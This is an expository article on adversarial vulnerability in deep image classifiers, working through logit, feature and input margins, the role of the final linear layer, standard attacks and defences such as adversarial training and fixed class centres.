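# Margins in feature space: how the final linear layer of a deep classifier bears on its adversarial vulnerability

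## A deep classifier as a feature map and a linear head

A deep classifier is a neural network of many layers that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. These networks reach high accuracy on ordinary photographs, but a change too small for a person to see can switch the class they predict. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in stability guarantees, credits two groups with the discovery. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues altered inputs to evade support vector machines (an older type of classifier) and neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named the altered inputs adversarial examples.

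One way to study adversarial vulnerability is to split the network just before its last layer. The layers before the split turn the image into a list of numbers, and the last layer, which is linear, turns that list into one score per class. Researchers disagree about how much of the vulnerability comes from each part.

### From an image to a class

A classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, sorts each photograph into one of ten classes, such as aeroplane, cat or frog. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the input $x$ is a list of 3,072 numbers. All the layers except the last form the feature map $h$, which turns $x$ into a new list, the feature vector $z = h(x)$. In ResNet-18, a widely used network, $z$ has 512 entries. The last layer has 5,130 of the network's roughly 11 million parameters, and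 the feature map has the rest.

That last layer is the linear head. For each class $k$ it holds a weight vector $w_k$, as long as $z$, and a single number $b_k$. It gives the class the score

$$f_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k,$$

where the dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up. These scores are the logits. The softmax turns them into positive numbers that sum to one, which one can read as probabilities:

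$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}.$$

The classifier predicts the class with the highest logit, the argmax of the logits. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so this class also has the highest probability.

Suppose there are only three classes, and the logits for a picture of a cat are 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for frog. The softmax gives 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%, so the network predicts cat. Doubling every number in the head changes the logits to 10, 6 and 0 and raises the probability of cat to about 98%, but it doesn't change the predicted class for this or any other image. A high softmax probability is therefore weak evidence that a prediction is hard to overturn, because it depends on the scale of the logits, which has no effect on any decision.

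### The size of a perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to the input such that the network misclassifies $x + \delta$. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) defines an adversarial example by both a measure of the size of $\delta$ and a limit on that size. Two measures dominate the literature. The $\ell_2$ size of $\delta$ is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The $\ell_\infty$ size is the largest absolute entry, so a limit on it caps the change to each pixel value separately and allows all of them to change at once. Zhao concedes that neither measure matches human perception closely, but a limit on either one specifies exactly which perturbations the attacker may use.

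Image files usually store a colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to scale it to between 0 and 1. An $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, the most common one for CIFAR-10, lets each colour value change by up to 8 of its 255 steps, so a red value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. If all 3,072 values change by the full 8 steps, the $\ell_2$ size of the perturbation is about 1.74. The usual $\ell_2$ limit for CIFAR-10 is a weaker threat, because it is only 0.5, or little more than 2 steps per value when spread evenly.

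To find out how much damage a budget allows, one needs the dual norm. Suppose that some score changes at the rate $g_i$ when the $i$-th input value changes, so that a perturbation shifts the score by $g \cdot \delta$. The largest shift within the limit $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$ is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} g \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \, \|g\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1,$$

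and $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual norm of $\|\cdot\|_p$. The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual. The dual of $\ell_\infty$ is $\ell_1$, the sum of the absolute entries, because the attacker's best move is to push every value to the limit in whichever direction does harm.

This sum can be large when the input has many dimensions. If all 3,072 rates have size 0.01, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 per value can shift the score by about 0.96. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel and shift it by about 0.017, which is about 55 times less. This partly explains why networks can cope with noise and still fail against an adversary.

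### Attacks

An attacker who knows a network's weights can compute the gradient of its loss with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. The loss is usually the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, which grows as the probability of the true class $y$ shrinks. The fast gradient sign method takes the best single step under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, which, by the dual-norm calculation, moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign. Because the gradient changes as the image does, projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. After every step, it moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge of that range. Attackers often repeat the search from several random starting points, since one run can get stuck.

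A search that fails proves little. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, retested more than 50 published models that their creators had presented as robust. In all cases but one they got a lower figure than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10%. Their tool, AutoAttack, has since become the standard test. It combines four attacks and leaves the user no settings to tune:

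- two versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, one with the cross-entropy as its loss and one with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the network for its outputs.

Large logits can make a network look robust without moving any class boundary away from the images. When the logits are large, the softmax puts almost all the probability on one class, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found this in a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues, where nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. They divided the logits by a constant, which changes no prediction, and the same attack then gave a much more accurate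 estimate of the model's robustness.

### Adversarial training

The main defence builds the attack into training. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, posed it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \text{loss}\big(x + \delta,\, y;\, \theta\big) \right].$$

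The inner problem is to find the perturbation that raises the loss most, and the outer problem is to adjust the network's parameters $\theta$ to keep the loss low under that perturbation. In practice, one replaces each training image with the result of an attack on it and then trains as usual. The attack must be repeated throughout training because the worst perturbation changes as the network does.

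This lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examines the 98 CIFAR-10 models on the public leaderboard RobustBench with a perturbation limit of 8/255. On average, they classify 87.49% of clean images correctly, and 53.44% under AutoAttack. The most robust model reaches 93.6% and 75.28%, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on clean images. The robust models' clean accuracy is on average 12.01 percentage points below that of the best ordinary classifier, but part of this gap is due to stronger designs among the ordinary networks. The average gap is 7.59 points when each robust model is compared with an ordinary network of the same or a closely related design.

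### Robust accuracy from above and from below

The 75.28% figure is an estimate of robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation of the stated size. No attack can try every perturbation, so AutoAttack's four searches may all miss one that would make the network misclassify an image. The true robust accuracy is therefore at most the measured one.

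Proofs, by contrast, give a lower bound on the share of images that are robust. A verifier computes bounds on the logits over the whole set of permitted perturbations and checks that the true class always has the highest logit. Exact bounds take a lot of computation, so practical verifiers often use looser ones or run out of time, and then fail to prove robustness for some robust images.

The gap between the two estimates can be very large. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) measured both on small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Their adversarially trained network classified 73.55% of clean images correctly and 41.99% under AutoAttack. The verifier proved none of the first ten images robust within its limit of 1,000 seconds, so they put the proven share at about zero. The network's true robust accuracy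 could therefore be almost anywhere below 42%. They then trained a second network with an objective that also includes an upper bound on the worst-case loss. It reached 36.69% under AutoAttack and 35.84% with proof, so its true robust accuracy is known to within a percentage point. Its clean accuracy was 53.69%, almost 20 points lower than the first network's.

### The Lipschitz constant

Some proofs use a simpler quantity, a cap on how fast a function can change. A function $F$ is $L$-Lipschitz if

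$$\|F(x) - F(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all } x, x',$$

and the smallest such $L$ is its Lipschitz constant. With $L = 3$, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.3. For a linear layer under the $\ell_2$ norm, the constant is the largest factor by which its matrix stretches any vector. The constants of successive layers multiply to give a bound for the whole network. This bound is easy to compute and usually far too pessimistic, since it assumes that every layer stretches the change as much as it can and that all of these worst cases coincide. A network with a known and small constant does offer a guarantee: the lead of the top logit then yields a certified radius, a distance within which no perturbation can change the class.

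### Three margins

How close a network is to changing its mind about an image has three different measures, one for each stage of the computation.

A logit gap is the difference between the predicted class's logit and that of one other class. The logit margin is the smallest of these gaps. For the cat image, with logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for frog, the gap is 2 over dog and 5 over frog, so the margin is 2.

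The feature margin is the distance from the feature vector $z$ to the nearest class boundary in feature space. Two classes $i$ and $j$ tie where $w_i \cdot z + b_i = w_j \cdot z + b_j$, and the solutions form a hyperplane. The distance from $z$ to this hyperplane is the gap between the two logits divided by the length of $w_i - w_j$.

The input margin is the size of the smallest change to the image that changes the predicted class. This margin is the one that matters for security, because an attacker can change the features and logits only by changing pixels. A correctly classified image counts towards robust accuracy at $\varepsilon$ exactly when its input margin exceeds $\varepsilon$.

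The input margin is also the one that nobody can compute exactly for a network of practical size. The feature map bends the class boundaries in image space in ways that depend on every layer. Even deciding whether any perturbation within a given limit changes the class is NP-complete for ordinary ReLU networks, as Brau and colleagues note, so the worst-case running time of every known method grows faster than any polynomial in the network's size. Researchers instead use attacks, which search for small perturbations that change the class. Any such perturbation is at least as large as the input margin, so the smallest one found gives an upper bound.

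Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, obtained such bounds by running FAB with no limit on perturbation size on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and of the related CIFAR-100. They then compared the share of images that were correctly classified with an estimated margin above 8/255 to the robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points across the CIFAR-10 models and 0.48 across the CIFAR-100 models. The two kinds of attack agree well, though both could miss the same perturbations.

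The logit margin and the feature margin, by contrast, can be computed from the same forward pass that produces the prediction. But neither is a distance in pixel space, so a large margin can be misleading. Brau and colleagues give the example of a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary ResNet-56 has a logit margin of 10.2, which falls to zero within an $\ell_2$ distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same image, more than three times as large.

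There are three views of how the head relates to adversarial vulnerability. One is that the head contributes to it, because its weight vectors can place class boundaries needlessly close to the features. Another is that the feature map determines how far a change in the pixels moves the features, and the head only measures the result. Ngnawé and colleagues defend a third view, which applies only to robustly trained networks. They find that the logit margin in these networks ranks images in much the same order as the input margin, and so can be used to identify the vulnerable ones. The disagreement is over how unequal the distances between the class weight vectors are, and how much of a margin in feature space carries over to the input.

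## The distance to a class boundary and the role of the weight differences

In feature space, the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ is the hyperplane

$$(w_i - w_j)\cdot z + (b_i - b_j) = 0.$$

If $z$ has two entries, the hyperplane is a line, and for the 512 features of ResNet-18 it is a flat set with 511 dimensions. The weight difference $w_i - w_j$ is perpendicular to the hyperplane. If $z$ and $z'$ are two points on the hyperplane, subtracting one equation from the other cancels the biases and leaves $(w_i - w_j)\cdot(z - z') = 0$, so every direction within the hyperplane is at right angles to $w_i - w_j$. Changing the biases shifts the hyperplane without rotating it.

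### Convex cells and bent boundaries

The network predicts class $i$ where $f_i$ is at least as large as every other logit. With ten classes, this gives nine conditions, each of which confines $z$ to one side of a hyperplane. The region that meets all nine is the cell of class $i$. It is a convex polyhedron, so its faces are flat and the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The line stays inside because each logit gap is a linear function of $z$ plus a constant, so its value at a point between $z$ and $z'$ is a weighted average of its values at the two ends. If neither end value is negative, the average isn't either.

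A ten-class classifier has 45 pairwise hyperplanes, but large parts of them are not decision boundaries. For example, a tie between the cat and dog logits doesn't affect the prediction where the frog logit is highest.

In input space the same boundary consists of the images $x$ for which $(w_i - w_j)\cdot h(x) + b_i - b_j = 0$. It is usually bent, because $h$ is not linear. Suppose $h(x) = (x_1^2, x_2)$ and two classes tie where $z_1 = z_2$. The boundary is a straight line in feature space, but in input space it is the parabola $x_2 = x_1^2$, and the region below it is not convex. Many networks use the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, as their only nonlinear step. In these networks $h$ is linear within each of many small regions, so the boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. Smooth activation functions produce a curved boundary.

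Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, tested how far one class region departs from convexity. They trained a 12-layer network to tell ships from aeroplanes in CIFAR-10 and drew straight lines in image space between all pairs of test ships that the network classified correctly. Of these lines, 11% left the ship region. In feature space, a straight line between the feature vectors of the same two ships could never leave the cell. The boundary in image space may bend mostly in a few directions, though. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, cite measurements by Fawzi and colleagues, who found that the boundary near natural images is flat in most directions and curved in very few.

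### The distance in feature space

Suppose that the network predicts class $i$ for a sample with feature vector $z$. If $z$ moves by $\eta$, the gap over class $j$ changes by $(w_i - w_j)\cdot\eta$, and the sample reaches the boundary when this change cancels the gap. The quickest route goes straight against the weight difference. Each unit of distance along it closes the gap by $\|w_i - w_j\|_2$, and no other direction closes it faster. The Euclidean distance is therefore

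$$d_{ij}(z) = \frac{f_i - f_j}{\|w_i - w_j\|_2}.$$

For any other $\ell_p$ norm the argument is the same, with the dual norm $\|w_i - w_j\|_q$ in the denominator.

The feature margin is the smallest of these distances over all rival classes:

$$\min_{j \neq i} \frac{f_i - f_j}{\|w_i - w_j\|_q}.$$

The nearest point on the nearest hyperplane always lies on the boundary of the cell. If the straight path to that point left the cell early, the path would first cross another hyperplane, which would then be nearer. The nearest point on a more distant hyperplane can lie outside the cell, where that hyperplane separates no classes.

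The choice of norm can decide which class counts as nearest. If a weight difference has only one non-zero entry, its $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ norms are equal. If all 512 entries have the same size, the $\ell_1$ norm is $\sqrt{512}$, or about 22.6, times the $\ell_2$ norm. Two weight differences with the same $\ell_2$ norm can therefore have very different $\ell_1$ norms.

The nearest boundary point also may not be the feature vector of any image. Each feature of ResNet-18 is an average of ReLU outputs, so it can't be negative, but the nearest point on the hyperplane may well have negative entries. The feature margin measures how far $z$ can move in any direction before the head's prediction changes, whether or not the feature map can produce that movement.

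### Three classes and two samples

The runner-up is the class with the smallest logit gap, but it need not be the class with the nearest boundary. A small example with two features makes this concrete. Let all biases be zero and let

$$w_1 = (2, 0), \quad w_2 = (1.5, 0), \quad w_3 = (2, -3).$$

The difference $w_1 - w_2$ is $(0.5, 0)$, which has length 0.5, and $w_1 - w_3$ is $(0, 3)$, which has length 3. The network predicts class 1 for both of the following samples.

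| Sample | Feature vector | Logits | Distance to class 2 | Distance to class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1) | 8, 6, 5 | 2 / 0.5 = 4 | 3 / 3 = 1 |
| B | (3, 4) | 6, 4.5, −6 | 1.5 / 0.5 = 3 | 12 / 3 = 4 |

Class 2 is the runner-up for sample A, with a logit only 2 below the top, but its boundary is four times as far away as that of class 3, whose logit is 3 below the top. In a drawing of the feature plane, classes 1 and 2 have equal logits on the vertical axis, where $z_1 = 0$, and classes 1 and 3 have equal logits on the horizontal axis, where $z_2 = 0$. The cell of class 1 is the quarter of the plane in which both features are positive, and sample A, at (4, 1), is close to its lower edge.

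The two margins also rank the samples differently. Sample B has the smaller logit margin, 1.5 against 2, but the larger feature margin, 3 against 1. This reversal comes entirely from the unequal lengths of the weight differences. If the lengths were all equal, the runner-up would always be the class with the nearest boundary, and both margins would rank all samples the same way.

### From the features back to the input

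An attacker changes pixels, so the distance in feature space is only part of the answer. To estimate the rest, one replaces the feature map with a linear approximation around the image. The Jacobian $J$ is the table of rates at which each feature changes with each input value. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 it has 512 rows and 3,072 columns. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$h(x + \delta) \approx h(x) + J\delta,$$

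and the gap over class $j$ becomes approximately

$$(f_i - f_j) + \big(J^\top (w_i - w_j)\big)\cdot\delta.$$

This has the same form as before, with $J^\top(w_i - w_j)$ in place of the weight difference. The input margin towards class $j$, the size of the smallest perturbation that produces a tie with $j$, is therefore

$$\text{input margin towards } j \;\approx\; \frac{f_i - f_j}{\|J^\top (w_i - w_j)\|_q}.$$

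The vector in the denominator is the gradient of the logit gap with respect to the input, and a single backward pass computes it without forming $J$.

Now let $u_{ij}$ be the weight difference divided by its own length, so that it is the unit normal of the boundary. The estimate splits into two factors:

$$\frac{f_i - f_j}{\|J^\top (w_i - w_j)\|_q} \;=\; \frac{f_i - f_j}{\|w_i - w_j\|_2} \;\Big/\; \|J^\top u_{ij}\|_q .$$

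The first factor is the Euclidean distance to the boundary in feature space. The second, $\|J^\top u_{ij}\|_q$, is the gain, which is the farthest an input change of unit size can move the feature vector towards the boundary. If the gain is 10, a feature distance of 4 corresponds to an input margin of 0.4.

The gain uses the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation. The length of the weight difference appears in both factors and cancels, so the choice of norm for the features does not affect the estimate.

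Suppose the feature map in the example is $h(x) = (10x_1, x_2)$. Sample A then comes from the input (0.4, 1) and sample B from (0.3, 4). The gain is 10 towards the class 2 boundary, which is reached by moving along the first feature, and 1 towards the class 3 boundary. In input space, sample A is 4/10 = 0.4 from the class 2 boundary and 1 from the class 3 boundary. Sample B is 3/10 = 0.3 from the class 2 boundary and 4 from the class 3 boundary. These distances are exact because the feature map is linear.

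| Margin | Sample A | Sample B | Closer to a boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 2 (class 2) | 1.5 (class 2) | B |
| Feature margin | 1 (class 3) | 3 (class 2) | A |
| Input margin | 0.4 (class 2) | 0.3 (class 2) | B |

The order of the two samples has reversed again, and the nearest class to A is again class 2. The logit margin happens to rank the samples correctly here, but it fails for another feature map with the same head. With $h(x) = (x_1, 10x_2)$, inputs with the same two feature vectors have input margins of 0.1 for A and 0.4 for B, which is the order the feature margin gives.

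The same factorisation applies outside image classification. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) studies paraphrases that change the output of a linear readout on a text. In its linearised model, an adversary can flip the decision exactly when the budget multiplied by the gain exceeds the margin. The share of texts that the adversary can flip is therefore the share for which the margin divided by the gain is below the budget. If the gain is zero and the margin is positive, no permitted change moves the score, at least to first order.

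### Changes that leave every prediction alone

For a given gap, a larger $\|w_i - w_j\|$ means a smaller distance to the class boundary. But these norms alone are not a reliable measure of vulnerability, because one can change a network's weights and features in several ways that give the norms almost any value without changing any predictions.

Adding the same vector $v$ to every $w_k$ changes every logit by the same amount, $v \cdot z$, so all gaps, probabilities and boundaries stay the same. Adding (0, 100) to the three weight vectors of the example changes their lengths from 2, 1.5 and 3.6 to about 100, 100 and 97, but the differences between them still have lengths 0.5 and 3. The length of a single class's weight vector therefore doesn't determine how close its boundaries are. In practice, weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, removes this freedom, because the sum of squares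 is smallest for the $v$ that makes the class vectors average to zero.

Multiplying all the final layer's weights and biases by a constant $c > 0$ multiplies every weight difference norm and every gap by $c$, so every distance stays the same. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) explains the convention that removes this redundancy in a support vector machine, which separates two classes with a single hyperplane. Every training point must have a score of at least 1 in absolute value, with equality for the closest points. Those points are then at distance $1/\|w\|$ from the boundary, so the smallest weights give the largest margin. This is a likely origin of the intuition that large weights mean small margins. The intuition doesn't carry over to deep classifiers because nothing holds their gaps at 1.

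Multiplying the features by $c$ and dividing the head's weights by $c$ leaves every logit the same, but shrinks every weight difference norm by a factor of $c$ and increases every feature margin by the same factor. The gain also grows by a factor of $c$, so the input margins don't change. With $c = 10$, sample A has a feature margin of 10 instead of 1, and an attacker still needs a perturbation of 0.4. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) points out that this rescaling is easy in a ReLU network. For positive $c$, multiplying the input of a ReLU by $c$ multiplies its output by $c$, so one can scale up any layer and undo the change in the next.

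To compare margins across networks, Jiang and colleagues had to remove this scale. They computed each feature's variance over the training samples, summed these variances, and divided every margin by the square root of the sum, which grows in proportion to the features. They then used the normalised margins at the input and three hidden layers to predict the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test accuracy. For 216 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, their regression reached an adjusted $R^2$ (the share of variation explained, corrected for the number of predictors) of 0.94, compared with 0.89 without the normalisation. For residual networks, normalisation raised the adjusted $R^2$ from 0.82 to 0.87 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.95 to 0.97 on CIFAR-100.

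These results concern accuracy on ordinary images, so they don't show that a large feature margin protects against attacks. There is also some reason to treat accuracy and protection against attacks separately. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) used the same normalised margins to rank the networks in eight other collections by test accuracy. The mean rank correlation with accuracy was 0.42 for margins averaged over all convolutional layers but only 0.24 for margins at the input, so the same formula evidently measures different things at different depths.

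If the last hidden layer is a plain ReLU layer, one can also scale each feature by a different factor and compensate in the head. In the example, moving the factor of 10 from the feature map to the head gives $h(x) = (x_1, x_2)$ and the weight vectors (20, 0), (15, 0) and (20, −3). All logits stay the same, but the weight difference norms are now 5 and 3 instead of 0.5 and 3, and the feature margins are 0.4 for sample A and 0.3 for sample B instead of 1 and 3. The ranking of the two samples by feature margin has reversed, although the classifier computes exactly the same function. Dividing by one number per layer, as Jiang and colleagues do, can't correct for this.

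A large weight difference norm therefore does not by itself indicate vulnerability. For a given feature map, the distance to a class boundary is the gap divided by this norm, so the norm matters relative to the gap. It also matters relative to the norms of the other pairs, which help determine which class is nearest. That comparison between pairs depends on how the network scales its individual features. Of the three margins, only the input margin is unaffected by all of these changes.

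### From DeepFool to margin losses

The distance formula is much older than deep learning for linear classifiers, but two papers brought it into the study of adversarial examples in the form that researchers now use. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, began with a classifier that is linear in the input itself. They described the region of each class as a convex polyhedron and found the nearest face by minimising

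$$\frac{|f_k - f_i|}{\|w_k - w_i\|_2}$$

over the rival classes $k$. They also gave the version with the dual norm for other measures of size.

For a deep network, DeepFool repeats this calculation. At the current image, it replaces each $w_k - w_i$ with the difference between the gradients of the two scores, finds the nearest of the resulting flat boundaries, and moves the image onto it. It then computes new gradients and repeats the step until the predicted class changes. Finally, it lengthens the perturbation by 2% to push the image just past the boundary. The procedure is greedy, so it is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

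DeepFool found much smaller perturbations than the fast gradient sign method. For one CIFAR-10 network, its average perturbation was 2.3% of the length of the image vector, against 12% for the fast gradient sign method. For GoogLeNet, a classifier for the large ImageNet collection, DeepFool's average was 0.19%. Ngnawé and colleagues estimated input margins with FAB, a refinement of DeepFool. According to *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, FAB also keeps the perturbed image within the valid range of pixel values, restarts from random points and biases each step towards the original image.

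Repeating such measurements during training can separate the effect of the gap from that of the denominator. Mickisch and colleagues ran DeepFool on 1,000 images after every epoch (one pass through the training data). The average input margin jumped in the first epoch and then declined, even while training and test error were still falling. They saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and two simpler image collections. Training with the cross-entropy normally widens the logit gaps. If it did so here, the gradients in the denominator must have grown faster than the gaps, so a growing logit margin can't by itself count as progress towards robustness. The input margin declined much less under adversarial training.

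Elsayed and colleagues turned the formula into a training objective. They write the linearised distance as

$$\frac{|f_i - f_j|}{\|\nabla_x f_i - \nabla_x f_j\|_q}$$

and penalise the network whenever a training sample's distance to a rival class is below a chosen value. They also note that one can replace $x$ with the output of any hidden layer. At the last hidden layer the two gradients are simply $w_i$ and $w_j$, so the approximation becomes exact and gives the distance between $z$ and the hyperplane. The formula of Elsayed and colleagues thus covers both the feature margin and the estimated input margin. Huang and colleagues had derived it independently in 2015 for adversarial training.

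Networks trained with this loss were more accurate under attack than ordinary ones. On ImageNet, at a perturbation size of 0.1, accuracy under the fast gradient sign method rose from 33% to 44%. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, applying the loss at all layers worked better than applying it only at the input. Both results come from tests with the fast gradient sign method and its iterated version, which are weak attacks compared with the later AutoAttack, so the true gain in robustness may be smaller.

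To save computation, Elsayed and colleagues treat the denominator in the loss as a constant when they compute the weight updates, but they recalculate it at every step. Scaling up the whole head therefore counts as an increase in the margin within one update, and the next recalculation cancels that increase. On MNIST, they found little difference in accuracy between this shortcut and the full calculation.

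### Where the linearisation fails

In feature space the distance formula is exact. In input space it assumes that the gap keeps shrinking at its initial rate all the way to the boundary. Suppose that the gap $g$ shrinks at the rate $s$ at the start of a path in a fixed direction, and let $R$ be the amount by which the true gap at the boundary exceeds the linear prediction. The true distance along that path is then

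$$t = \frac{g + R}{s}.$$

If the gap shrinks more slowly than the gradient indicates, $R$ is positive and the estimate $g/s$ is too small; if it shrinks faster, the estimate is too large and makes the image look safer than it is. *Neural Expansion* (2026) uses this kind of expansion to prove a lower bound on the distance, subtracting the size of the remainder from the gap. The bound is informative only when the remainder is smaller than the gap, and calculating the remainder exactly would require knowing where the boundary is.

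Yousefzadeh and O'Leary measured the error of the linear estimate on their network for ships and aeroplanes. For each image, they used several general-purpose optimisation programs to search for the nearest point at which the two classes tie. The problem has many local solutions, so they can't be certain that they found the nearest tie, but the programs almost always agreed. The linear estimate was too small by a factor of about 2 for images within 0.01 of the boundary, and sometimes by a factor of 20 or more for images farther away.

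Most of that error was in the distance rather than the choice of direction. A path along the direction of the gradient reached the boundary at a distance that was on average only 1.06 times that of the nearest tie found. However, the gradient often pointed at a large angle away from that tie, and the angle tended to grow with distance. For 7% of the images, the path left the range of valid pixel values before it reached any boundary.

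Their network was small and unusual, so factors of 20 may not be typical. It had a smooth activation function with adjustable steepness, took 200 wavelet coefficients (numbers that summarise patterns at different scales) as input instead of pixels, and had a test accuracy of 84%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that DeepFool usually changed the class in fewer than three steps, which would be surprising if the first step had covered only a twentieth of the distance. However, a small number of steps doesn't rule out steps that were too long, since those also change the class.

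One source of overlong steps is avoidable. The formula should use logits, but Mickisch and colleagues describe DeepFool as linearising the class probabilities. Both have the same boundary, where the two classes tie, and yet they give different estimates. With two classes and a logit gap $g$, the difference between the probabilities is $\tanh(g/2)$. Dividing it by the length of its own gradient gives

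$$\frac{\sinh(g)}{\|\nabla_x g\|} \quad \text{instead of} \quad \frac{g}{\|\nabla_x g\|}.$$

The two agree for small gaps, but at a gap of 5 the first is almost 15 times the second, so the estimate is far too large even for a network whose logits are linear in the input. The cause is the flattening of the softmax, which can also stall an attack on the cross-entropy.

An error changes the ranking of samples only if it differs between them, so a factor of 2 that applied to every image would leave the order intact. The errors that Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found grew with the distance, which would change the spacing between samples more than their order, but they did not test the ranking. For a single image, an unknown factor rules out a guarantee even if it is constant. A guarantee requires replacing the gain at the image with an upper bound that holds throughout the region, such as the Lipschitz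 constant that *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) uses to turn a logit margin into a certified radius.

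## The view that the linear head is a source of fragility

The head is the easiest part of a network to replace. With 64 features and ten classes, it has only 650 parameters, and the distance formula shows how they determine the class boundaries in feature space. Some researchers conclude that ordinary training sets these parameters poorly. Cross-entropy doesn't limit the length of the class weight vectors or force them to point in well-separated directions, so some boundaries may pass close to the features of correctly classified images. If that is the problem, a better-arranged head would make a network more robust with almost no extra computation.

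### Two complaints about ordinary training

Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) argue in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* that this makes it a poor training signal for the feature map. Feature vectors with about the same loss lie between two parallel hyperplanes, but the loss does not pull them together. The loss also never reaches zero and keeps falling as the features move away from the boundary, so training can spread them over a growing volume until batch normalisation, which rescales activations inside the network, limits the spread.

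Pang and colleagues argue that scatter matters because robust learning needs more data. Schmidt and colleagues had shown that a robust classifier can require many more training samples than an ordinary one. Pang and colleagues proposed packing the existing training images more tightly in feature space, so that each has many neighbours of its own class. Their theorems concern the density of the features, and the idea that greater density improves robust accuracy is an intuition they support with experiments.

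Xu, Li and Yang (2021), in *An Orthogonal Classifier for Improving the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, object to long weight vectors instead. If one ignores the biases, the network classifies a sample of class $y$ correctly when

$$\|w_y\| \cos\theta_y \ge \|w_j\| \cos\theta_j \quad \text{for every other class } j,$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between $z$ and $w_k$. A long $w_y$ can meet this condition with a small $\cos\theta_y$. Xu and colleagues take a small cosine to mean that the feature vector is near the boundary, and conclude that all weight vectors should have the same length.

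That inference fails in the three-class example. Sample A, at (4, 1), is almost aligned with $w_1 = (2, 0)$ (cosine 0.97), but its feature margin is only 1. Sample B, at (3, 4), has a cosine of only 0.6 and a feature margin of 3. The boundary depends on the differences between weight vectors, so a sample's angle to a single weight vector is a poor guide to its margin. Xu and colleagues also cite the DeepFool paper for the claim that vulnerable networks learn features too close to the boundary, but DeepFool measures distances between images rather than between features.

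The two complaints are also hard to combine. When the head is fixed, a feature vector that moves outwards to lower its loss also moves further from the decision boundary. Pang and colleagues are therefore objecting to features that move too far from the boundary, while Xu and colleagues object to features that stay too close to it. Both groups still propose almost the same remedy.

### Fixed centres at maximal spacing

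Before training, Pang and colleagues choose a fixed point in feature space for each class, which they call its centre. All centres have the same length, 10 in their experiments, and an algorithm makes the smallest angle between any two as large as possible. The centres then form a simplex, an arrangement that ordinary training can also drift towards in a process called neural collapse. With ten classes, the angle between any two centres is about 96° and the distance between them is 14.9.

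The feature map then learns to send each image to the centre of its class. The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss is half the squared distance,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|z - c_y\|_2^2,$$

with no softmax. A new image goes to the class with the nearest centre. A feature vector exactly on its centre has a feature margin of 7.45, half the distance to any other centre.

Pang and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 on unaltered CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs and attacked it with 50 steps of projected gradient descent at 8/255. Accuracy under attack was 3.6% with the ordinary loss and 24.8% with fixed centres, while clean accuracy barely changed, from 92.9% to 92.7%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under a ten-step attack rose from 8.0% to 23.4%. They also used Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation. The average $\ell_2$ size of that perturbation on CIFAR-10 grew from 0.07 to 0.17.

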